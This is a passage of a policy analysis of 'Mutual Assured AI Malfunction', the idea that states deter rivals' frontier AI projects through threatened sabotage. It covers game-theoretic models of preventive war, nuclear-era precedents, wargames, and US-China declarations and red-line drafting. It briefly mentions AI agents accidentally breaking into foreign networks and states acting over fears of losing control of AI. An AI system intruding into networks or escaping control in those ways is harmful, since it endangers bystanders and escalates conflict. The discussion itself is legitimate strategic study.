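| Warning of the act | No | Big projects are visible now, and inspections could help later |
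| Clear attribution | No | Unnecessary, because a project can fail without anyone knowing who attacked it |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | Unnecessary, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation |
| A response that almost certainly works | Unclear | Large projects are currently easy to disrupt |
| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear | The risk of losing control gives states another reason to intervene |
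| Mutual understanding | No | Talks and declared ladders can build it |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that some of these conditions don't apply, because MAIM deters mainly through denial rather than retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A developer may hesitate to spend $100 billion on a project that somebody will probably ruin, even if the developer never learns who did it.

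Attribution still matters because the victim will look for a culprit even if the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't require one, and it may retaliate against the wrong country. Mutual understanding matters even more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it, and they recall the nuclear-era warning that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word.

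### Secure against criminals, exposed to states

MAIM works only if developers' security stops criminals but not rival governments. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a company could keep out a superpower, so they concentrate on keeping weights from less capable thieves. This would mean roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Most frontier developers seem to be at about that level, but only because they haven't managed to do better.

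Keeping them there on purpose would be difficult, because the same fix often keeps out both criminals and spies. AI is also helping less skilled attackers do what once took an intelligence agency. A developer that improved its defences to keep up with criminals would gradually shut out states as well, while one that didn't would eventually lose its weights to a gang. A weakness that lets China monitor an American project might also let North Korea copy the model and sell it.

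Companies also have their own reasons to improve security. If Anthropic's experiments with isolated networks succeed, its models will be harder to steal, which nearly everyone wants. Its training runs will also be harder to sabotage, and MAIM's supporters might see that as a drawback.

Barnett and Scher ask whether states could deliberately expose their projects to the right attackers, through some acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". It is hard to imagine an American president defending such an arrangement to Congress. Inspections are more promising because a developer could lock its weights away from everybody and still let a rival's inspectors confirm that it wasn't automating its research.

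Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this objection directly. They say that strong protection would take time and slow a developer down, and that states should avoid fortifying projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. The delay helps explain why projects are vulnerable today, but it is less reassuring about a future in which governments, afraid of losing everything, decide to accept that delay.

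### What if only missiles would work?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a frontier project with government backing could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own software flaws, and might become almost impossible to hack. Better surveillance could also expose insiders working for a rival. If both happened, covert operations and overt cyberattacks would be useless, and a state could stop the project only by bombing it.

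They think this would be dangerously unstable. A government might fire missiles at a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. The attack could lead to nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja were replying to other critics, and their essay does not discuss this case in detail. Their proposals are still relevant, since rivals that agreed not to fortify their projects would keep the milder options available. But such an agreement would be harder to apply to software than to bunkers, which inspectors can see, because customers and regulators expect companies to fix software flaws, even thousands of them.

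Despite these worries, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence. They oppose racing to build AI that matches humans at every mental task, and point out that a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They can't say which risk is greater. They are also undecided about whether a standoff would make AI safer. It might give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems, or it might encourage each country to build systems that seek power over its enemies.

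### Do Washington and Beijing think this way?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on its data centres, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. They also expect Chinese analysts to understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. This is a good reason to expect that both China and the United States are preparing some options for sabotage. But preparing an option is much easier than deciding to use it, and armed forces plan for many wars that their leaders never intend to fight.

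Mazarr thinks that neither government yet sees the contest in MAIM's terms. American officials and AI leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay there. He says most reports on official Chinese views agree that Chinese experts don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. They see a more gradual competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model, and open models could win China influence abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2025 research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that public statements and evidence about investment didn't support the view that China was racing to build human-level AI.

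These are outsiders' accounts of what Chinese officials believe, and those officials have reasons to hide their fears and any interest in sabotage. Still, the accounts are evidence against the claim that MAIM is already the default. MAIM depends on both sides recognising the standoff, so it can't be operating if neither does, although the vulnerability to sabotage that could produce it may already exist.

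Some specialists doubt the whole MAIM framework. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites it as an example of the hype, especially among technologists, about how AI will affect deterrence. Researchers at RAND have mainly responded by proposing alternatives. Mazarr recommends combining promises of restraint with resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI industries to be harder to knock out, which is nearly the opposite of keeping them vulnerable, as MAIM would.

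### Why no sabotage became public in 2026

AI capabilities rose quickly in 2026, and developers talked openly about automating their own research. Yet no government publicly admitted to sabotaging a rival's frontier project or accused another of doing so. Someone who doubts MAIM might see this as evidence that states won't carry out such threats, but a supporter could reply that it also fits another explanation, that nobody had crossed the line yet because people still directed the research.

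The gap between the United States and China may also have stayed small enough to tolerate. Chinese developers could copy skills from American models by distillation, and strong open-weight models helped everyone else keep up. A follower that can catch up easily has little reason to risk a war by attacking the leader. MIRI asks in its essay why governments don't already use threats or sabotage "beyond export controls". The controls may be part of the answer, because they gave the United States a safer way to slow its rival down.

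Or the sabotage may have happened without becoming public, as Stuxnet did for years. Say that an analyst began the year thinking there was a 50 percent chance that some state was covertly sabotaging a frontier project, and that any such campaign had a 10 percent chance of becoming public within the year. After a year without news, the analyst should lower the estimate only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47 percent.

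A state couldn't bomb a frontier data centre in the United States or China without the world finding out, so the lack of reported attacks in 2026 does show that neither country had reached the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. It is very weak evidence about activity on the lower rungs, where MAIM's supporters expect most of it to take place.

Better evidence would come from how governments treat their own projects. If Washington or Beijing held back a developer or agreed to inspections because it feared sabotage by a rival, the threat would be working as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. A government that rushed to fortify its data centres would also be taking the threat seriously, but it would be trying to make itself less vulnerable to sabotage rather than accepting limits on its projects.

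## Could a red line bring on the conflict it is meant to prevent?

A government that starts fortifying its data centres gives its rivals a reason to sabotage them before the work is finished. A threat can have a similar effect, because a state that expects to be weaker later may prefer a confrontation now. Whether red lines around AI would prevent attacks or provoke them depends on how quickly AI shifts power, how sure each government is of what its rival is doing, and what happens when two governments make conflicting threats.

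### Why rivals may fail to make a deal

War destroys money and lives that both sides could have kept, so there is almost always a peaceful deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rivals sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously later, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is the stronger side. Even sincere leaders can't bind their successors or their future selves. The rival may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

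A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large the shift has to be. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as a year. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, and the winner would keep everything from then on. War costs each side *c* per period. The weight *d* measures how much a state values the next period compared with this one, so a payment of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total. Fighting now is worth

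(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

If the declining state waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole stake, 1, for the current period. By the next period, the declining state's chance of winning has fallen by *D*. The rival then needs to offer only *p* − *D* − *c*, just enough to make fighting pointless. Waiting is worth at most

1 + *d*(*p* − *D* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

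*dD* > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*).

For example, if *d* is 0.9, *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.07, so the declining state will attack if it expects its chance of winning to fall by about 8 percentage points or more. If it expects a fall of 10 points, fighting is worth 3 and waiting is worth at most 2.8. An equal split that lasted forever would be worth 5 to each side, but the declining state can't count on it because, after the shift, the rival could cut the declining state's share from 0.5 to 0.2 without giving it a reason to fight.

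The speed of a shift in power matters more than its final size. A state that expected to lose 30 points at once would attack, but one that lost 3 points in each of ten periods never would, because no single loss would reach the threshold. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found that large, rapid shifts underlie several routes to war that scholars had treated separately.

The cost of war matters too. With the same *d* and *p*, a cost above 0.4 would rule out an attack, because the declining state would do better to take the whole stake in this period than to fight, even if it expected to get nothing afterwards. A nuclear war would cost far more than that. But in the model, the worst peaceful outcome is getting nothing. Leaders who believed that a rival's AI would destroy their country might think peace was worse than that, and accept costs that would rule out an attack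 in the model.

### How quickly would AI shift power?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) study the danger of war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They consider three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

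The simple model also suggests that a strong state has more reason to attack than a weak one. If *p* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.1, the threshold falls from about 8 points to about 3, because the rival can offer little that victory wouldn't provide. A country that already had AGI might be the more likely attacker, if it used its advantage to keep everyone else from catching up. Most people who discuss sabotage instead imagine China attacking an American project to avoid falling behind.

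Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift the military balance enough to justify such an attack. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide bombs in the attacker's country. He points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. By the same logic, explosive economic growth wouldn't allow a country with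 AGI to conquer China or the United States.

This is a strong argument against panic, though it applies better to invasion than to lesser harms. A country could be safe from conquest and still fear losing its markets, its secrets or its influence abroad. Fearon also accepts that AGI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a while, and that the race to restore them would create new dangers.

Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief about what AI can do. According to the published version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits for whoever develops it first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, thinks this puts people who work on AI policy in a trap, because keeping governments ignorant of powerful AI seems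 crazy, but convincing them of its power may make an attack more likely.

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher whose essay appears in the same collection as Fearon's, advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that Washington has little control over this, since companies have strong reasons to attract investment with dramatic claims. Playing down AGI would also leave governments without plans if those claims turned out to be right.

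In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same point to argue against racing. The usual case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to go to war to stop the leader. The argument is strongest if both governments believe at the same time that superintelligence would give this advantage. If only the leader believes it, the leader might race without provoking anyone. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

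### Attacking on a suspicion

Fearon's model assumes that both sides know how far power will shift. A government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project would be much less certain. Suppose, again for illustration, that a dangerous project would cost the attacker 100 if nobody stopped it, and that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. The victim has a 30 percent chance of retaliating, which would cost the attacker 60. If *q* is the probability that the project really is dangerous, sabotage pays when

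*q* × 0.5 × 100 > 0.3 × 60.

The threat must be at least 36 percent likely to be real. A government could therefore decide to attack a project it thought was probably harmless.

| Situation | Chance that sabotage works | Chance of retaliation | How likely the threat must be before attacking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| Covert attack, rarely traced | 50% | 5% | 6% |
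| Firmer threat of retaliation | 50% | 60% | 72% |
| Better defences | 25% | 30% | 72% |

The second row suggests why covert sabotage is more tempting than a missile strike. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects would need very little investment, so even a tiny chance of success might be enough to justify them. The last two rows show that a developer can deter an attacker as much by halving the attacker's chance of success as the developer's government can by doubling the chance of retaliation. Better defences also make the project harder to damage if the attacker tries anyway, whereas retaliation comes after the damage.

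The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is ambiguity rather than AGI itself, because governments are likely to misjudge one another when they can't tell how far their rivals have got. She would therefore prefer fast progress that others can observe to a long period of secrecy. Published test results and estimates of each project's computing use would make that progress visible.

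Openness would help if the project were harmless. In the example, a rival that lowered its estimate of the danger from 50 to 20 percent would no longer have a reason to attack. But openness about a dangerous project could push the estimate towards 100 percent and make an attack more likely. Faster progress also shifts power in a shorter time, which is what makes an attack attractive in Fearon's model. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, adds that speed encourages companies to neglect safety and security. Brundage and Kreps disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that AI would do nearly every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

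Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious. In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, July 2025), Mueller observes that doubts about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaters from taking a great risk over a danger they can't see clearly. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of attack. Leaders who are unsure of the danger have good reason not to launch missiles, but they may still approve a covert operation that few people will ever hear about.

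### When the penalty is the other side's offence

In the table, a firmer threat of retaliation raises how sure a rival must be of the danger before it attacks from 36 to 72 percent. This would stop a rival that was 50 percent sure. A rival that was 80 percent sure would still attack, and would now be twice as likely to suffer retaliation. A red line against sabotage can therefore make attacks rarer while making each attack more likely to start a wider conflict.

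The risk is greater if the rival has its own red line. Suppose Country A has promised to answer sabotage with force, and Country B has promised to sabotage any project that fully automates AI research. If A's leading developer begins to do that, B has to attack or reveal that its threat was empty. If B attacks, A faces the same choice about retaliating.

Making both countries' threats more believable could reduce or increase the risk of war. If each country would carry out its threat 60 percent of the time, then when A crosses B's red line, there is a 36 percent chance that B attacks and A retaliates. If public vows by both leaders raise the 60 percent to 90, that chance rises to 81 percent. The vows then reduce the overall risk only if they make A less than half as likely to cross the line. A careful, unified government might well be deterred that much, but one that didn't know how close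 its companies were to the line might not be.

The usual ways of making a threat believable also conflict here. Mueller mentions that a state can place likely targets near civilians, so that attacking those targets looks more likely to lead to escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities. A country building remote sites might be showing restraint or looking for cheap land, and its rival would have trouble telling which.

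The United States and Iran had conflicting red lines before June 2025. The United States said it would not let Iran have a nuclear weapon, and Iran warned that it would strike American bases in the region if attacked. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran gave advance warning and then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within about a day. Both governments had carried out their threats, but they avoided a long war because Iran chose a mild form of retaliation and the United States chose not to respond. The next attack, in 2026, led to a regional war.

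Red lines on theft could also conflict. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the American think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. The options to study would include military strikes on Chinese data centres. CNAS doesn't speak for the US government, and planning an exercise is far from ordering an attack. Still, Chinese officials could reasonably doubt an American promise not to steal China's weights as long as China didn't steal America's.

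### What attacks on nuclear programmes suggest

The best historical comparison is with states that considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000, including those in which a government seriously considered an attack but didn't carry one out (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2010). They found that governments were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies.

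On those measures, the United States might well consider attacking a Chinese AI project. But the study covers attacks on states that didn't yet have nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so an attacker today would risk nuclear retaliation, which most of the governments in the study did not.

President Kennedy was so worried about China getting a nuclear bomb that in July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about preventing it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the question and concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month.

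In terms of Fearon's model, American officials decided that *D* was small. They seem to have been right, because the bomb didn't let China drive the United States out of Asia, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. An attack might also have missed its target, because American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

In 1969, after clashes on the Sino-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China already had a small nuclear arsenal, which makes this an unusually close comparison for AI. The Soviet Union didn't attack. Its threats probably helped bring China to border talks that October, but they also made an accidental war more likely, because Chinese leaders feared a surprise attack enough to leave Beijing and put their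 forces on alert.

In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The attack delayed one possible route to a bomb, and its supporters point out that Iraq never got one. However, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *International Security* in 2011 that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm commitment. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein began a secret and much more determined programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its full scale only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The attack may have helped create the threat it was meant to remove, although nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

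Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold their next round of talks. American aircraft bombed three sites on 22 June. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, before the attacks. It suspended cooperation with international inspectors after them, and the inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.

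The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. That war had broader aims than the nuclear programme, so it doesn't prove that the first attack failed. But the first attack left the attackers knowing less about the programme and gave Iran less reason to trust talks. Anyone planning to sabotage an AI project faces a similar problem, because a developer whose data centre had just burned down would probably hide its next project better.

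Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, but its retaliation still affected bystanders, including Amazon's customers in the Gulf. The nuclear cases suggest that states consider preventive attacks much more often than they carry them out, and that a successful attack may turn a rival's vague ambition into a determined secret effort.

### Evidence from games

No government has yet faced this decision over AI, so researchers have used exercises to study it. In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers report that players who think their government is falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying a transformative system, and that this concern has grown over time.

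*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, and thought there was too little time to follow the government's normal procedures.

Players in a game don't suffer the consequences of a real war, so games are a poor guide to how often governments would attack. They are better evidence of how people reason, and here the participants' beliefs about first-mover advantage influenced their choices much as Burdette and Demelash would expect.

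Mathematical models give broadly similar results. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a model of the competition and adds decisive "wonder weapons", then repeated rounds, then pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Adding shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, can create conditions for cooperation. But these results depend on the payoffs the modeller chose, and real governments may value the outcomes quite differently.

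### Promising not to attack

RAND researchers have proposed several ways to avoid a standoff based on sabotage. Mueller sorts the options into protecting AI projects, threatening to punish attackers, and reassuring or rewarding rivals so that they prefer peace. He expects any sensible strategy to mix these, but warns that some conflict. For example, sharing technology might calm a rival but could also make it better able to attack. He adds that China might not want to attack if it expected to copy American advances and put them to better use.

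Under Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, each would make its AI industry and wider society harder to disrupt by dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cyber security and preparing to operate through disruption.

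He argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas a standoff based on sabotage would make striking first the normal response. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, no single step would shift power enough to justify an attack, as Fearon's model predicts for gradual change.

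The promise not to attack is the weakest part because a government can break it as soon as it fears a sudden loss of power, which is the commitment problem the promise is meant to solve. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to work alone, and that a single dramatic threshold could change his assessment. Close monitoring could also look like preparation for an attack, since the intelligence it gathers would help an attacker choose targets.

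A supporter of threatened sabotage would add that under Mazarr's plan, nobody could stop a reckless project. A hardened data centre at home offers little protection if a rival is about to lose control of a dangerous system. Mazarr's answer is to prepare society for a series of smaller AI disasters, which is sensible if the disasters stay small.

### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller put even more weight on resilience. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, is inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack survives it and can still respond, so its owner doesn't have to fire first in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to have an AI industry that can also ride out an attack, and to be able to counter new military capabilities that a rival develops with AI.

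The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. This is useful when experts disagree so much about timing. A spare data centre, unlike a promise, also works if the rival is dishonest.

Mueller acknowledges in an earlier essay that companies may resist protective measures that make them less efficient, and that protecting part of an AI industry achieves little if an attacker can choose another part. The industry is also building very large sites, which Vogt and Kollars expect to become high-value targets (*Data Center Warfare*, 2026). Capabilities for countering a rival's military AI could look threatening too, especially if they involved attacking the rival's networks.

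Resilience also takes years to build, and a rival that expects to lose its ability to sabotage a project may attack while it still can. In the earlier example, better defences halve an attacker's chance of success and raise its threshold for attacking from 36 to 72 percent. A rival that thinks the danger is 50 percent likely would attack before the work is finished but not afterwards. Governments could reduce this temptation by starting with quick measures that are hard to see, such as moving spare copies of weights and fixing software, or by strengthening both countries' projects at a similar pace. The second option would require some coordination, which a government might find hard to defend at home while accusing its rival of theft.

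## What have governments declared, and how could a red line be written?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly said it would use force against a state that stole a frontier model's weights or sabotaged a training run. But some have promised to protect AI projects, and a few have issued general warnings that might cover an attack on one.

### What Washington has said

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) takes a defensive approach to theft. It directs defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. It also calls for standards for data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable states, but only for data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. The plan also directs intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which gives the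 administration good reason not to make spying a red line.

In March 2026 the White House published a more threatening document, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). It promises to secure the data, infrastructure and models behind American leadership in AI, and warns adversaries that "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." It also boasts of the operations against Iran's nuclear sites and Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A foreign official could reasonably infer that force is possible, but the strategy doesn't specify which acts would lead to force, how much harm they would have to do, or what the penalty would be.

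The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but again sets no penalty for states. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of systems' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A red line could protect the weights of those models, but a rival wouldn't know which models they were unless the US government told it.

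Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threat of sanctions over industrial-scale distillation is more specific than any of these documents, but it concerns copied outputs.

### Critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists 16 designated sectors, and AI isn't one of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in August that the government add it. The proposed sector would include model weights, chips and data centres, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

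Data centres are already partly on the list. The March strategy names them alongside hospitals and the power grid, and Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, described them to a House subcommittee as part of the communications and information technology sectors. But Representative Andy Ogles complained that nobody had settled which agency would lead the response to an attack on a large data centre, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026).

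Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that the AI industry was still lobbying for designation as critical infrastructure in late November. A government statement of 2 December, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), mentioned AI developers and cloud companies separately from "our critical infrastructure providers." This suggests that the industry as a whole had not been designated by then. Since July, however, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has been able to add individual companies to existing sectors.

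A designation would bring developers free security services and better intelligence about threats, but it wouldn't commit the government to retaliating on their behalf. It also has domestic drawbacks. Boguslaw describes the campaign as an attempt to let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens, at a time of growing public mistrust of the industry.

### Britain, the European Union, China and the UN

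In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, agreed on voluntary rules for peacetime conduct in cyberspace. One is that a state should not knowingly use hacking, contrary to international law, to damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report. A later group confirmed in 2021 that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so a government that designates its data centres as critical has a better claim that the rule protects them. But the rule carries no penalty, and a site that only trains models doesn't serve the public directly.

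The rule doesn't cover theft either. The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, addressed theft in November 2015 by repeating the promise Obama and Xi had made two months earlier, but that promise doesn't cover theft for intelligence purposes.

| Government | What it protects | Penalties its law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Data centres, as critical national infrastructure since September 2024 | Sanctions on hackers and their backers |
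| European Union | Data-centre and cloud providers, as a highly critical sector; developers must secure the most capable models | Sanctions for serious cyberattacks |
| China | Networks whose damage, failure or leaked data could gravely harm national security | Asset freezes and other sanctions on foreign attackers |

None of these governments has set a penalty specifically for attacks on AI. The Chinese definition includes leaked data, so it might cover stolen weights as well as sabotage. In its public statements on AI, however, Beijing has complained more about export controls than about possible attacks on its developers.

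The EU's 2019 sanctions rules are probably the best existing template for a red line on weight theft. They apply to cyberattacks with a "significant effect", which officials judge by factors including economic loss, the attacker's gain, the amount or nature of the stolen data, and the sensitivity of any commercial information. Copying a frontier model could qualify on several of these grounds even if every server kept running. The rules also cover some failed attempts. But member states must agree unanimously on each new sanction, so a single government that trades heavily with the attacker can block it.

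### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been trying to set up an emergency channel for AI since 2023. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In 2026, alarm in both capitals over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue, the first since the 2024 talks, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

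In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Bessent said the alerts would concern incidents that threaten national security. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert.

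Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, in which Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

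Neither government has published anything about the dialogue or the channel that covers attacks on AI projects. The agreement on military decisions doesn't forbid them either, since a human can order sabotage. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the alerts to concern accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network or accidentally shutting down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also included deliberate attacks that use AI, which are different from attacks on AI developers.

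The channel could still help after a suspected attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese training cluster by accident, Washington could say so before Beijing planned its retaliation. But Washington would have to know about the break-in. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

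States can also use a channel meant for accidents to send threats. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election.

### Seven choices in one paragraph

A declared red line on AI could be quite short. Here is an invented example:

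> If a foreign state copies the weights of a designated model, or stops work at a designated training site for more than seven days, we will freeze the assets of the organisations that carried out the act or benefited from it. We will act once two of our agencies have high confidence in who was responsible. A state that reports an accident within three days and helps repair the damage will face no penalty.

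Whoever drafts this has to make seven choices:

| Choice | In the example | A broader option, and its drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Copying weights or stopping work | "Harming our AI industry", which could cover ordinary competition |
| Level of harm | Any copying; seven days' stoppage | Any intrusion, which would happen too often to punish |
| Proof | High confidence from two agencies | Suspicion, which would punish more innocent states |
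| Sites and owners | A list | Everything its companies own, including buildings it can't defend |
| Penalty | Asset freezes | "All means", which rivals may not believe |
| Public or private | Public | Not a broader option, but a private warning lets the rival back down quietly |
| Exact or vague | Exact | "Serious" theft or damage, which leaves the rival guessing |

The last sentence of the example contains the assurance that threats often lack. It gives a state that has lost control of its AI agents a reason to admit it quickly. A saboteur could falsely claim to have lost control too, so the government might accept that explanation only once from the same country.

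The example also has a serious gap, because silent corruption could ruin a month of training without stopping work for even an hour. A better threshold for sabotage would be based on the training time lost, whatever the cause.

A list of protected sites can imply that everything else is fair game. Some critics made this objection after President Biden met President Putin in Geneva in June 2021, gave him a list of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and said they should be off limits to attack. About two weeks after the meeting, a gang thought to operate from Russia attacked the software company Kaseya, disrupting as many as 1,500 businesses, many of them small. Russia arrested alleged members of the gang the following January, reportedly at American request, so the warnings may have had some effect. But cooperation collapsed soon afterward, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

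A public list of AI sites would also help an enemy choose targets. A government could share the list privately instead, but then its allies and companies might not know what it had promised to protect.

### Should the threshold be exact?

The usual argument for vagueness is that an exact threshold lets an attacker work out how much it can do without punishment. Suppose a government promises to punish any attack that delays a developer's training by at least four weeks. A rival could carry out five attacks that each cause a three-week delay, setting the project back 15 weeks without crossing the line. US agencies already warn that state-backed hackers have been getting into American infrastructure networks so that they can disrupt them in a later crisis, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). The hackers haven't damaged anything yet, so a red line that only prohibits damage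 wouldn't cover these intrusions.

Vagueness also lets the government overlook an attack if the evidence is poor or the timing is bad, without visibly breaking its word the way Obama did over Syria.

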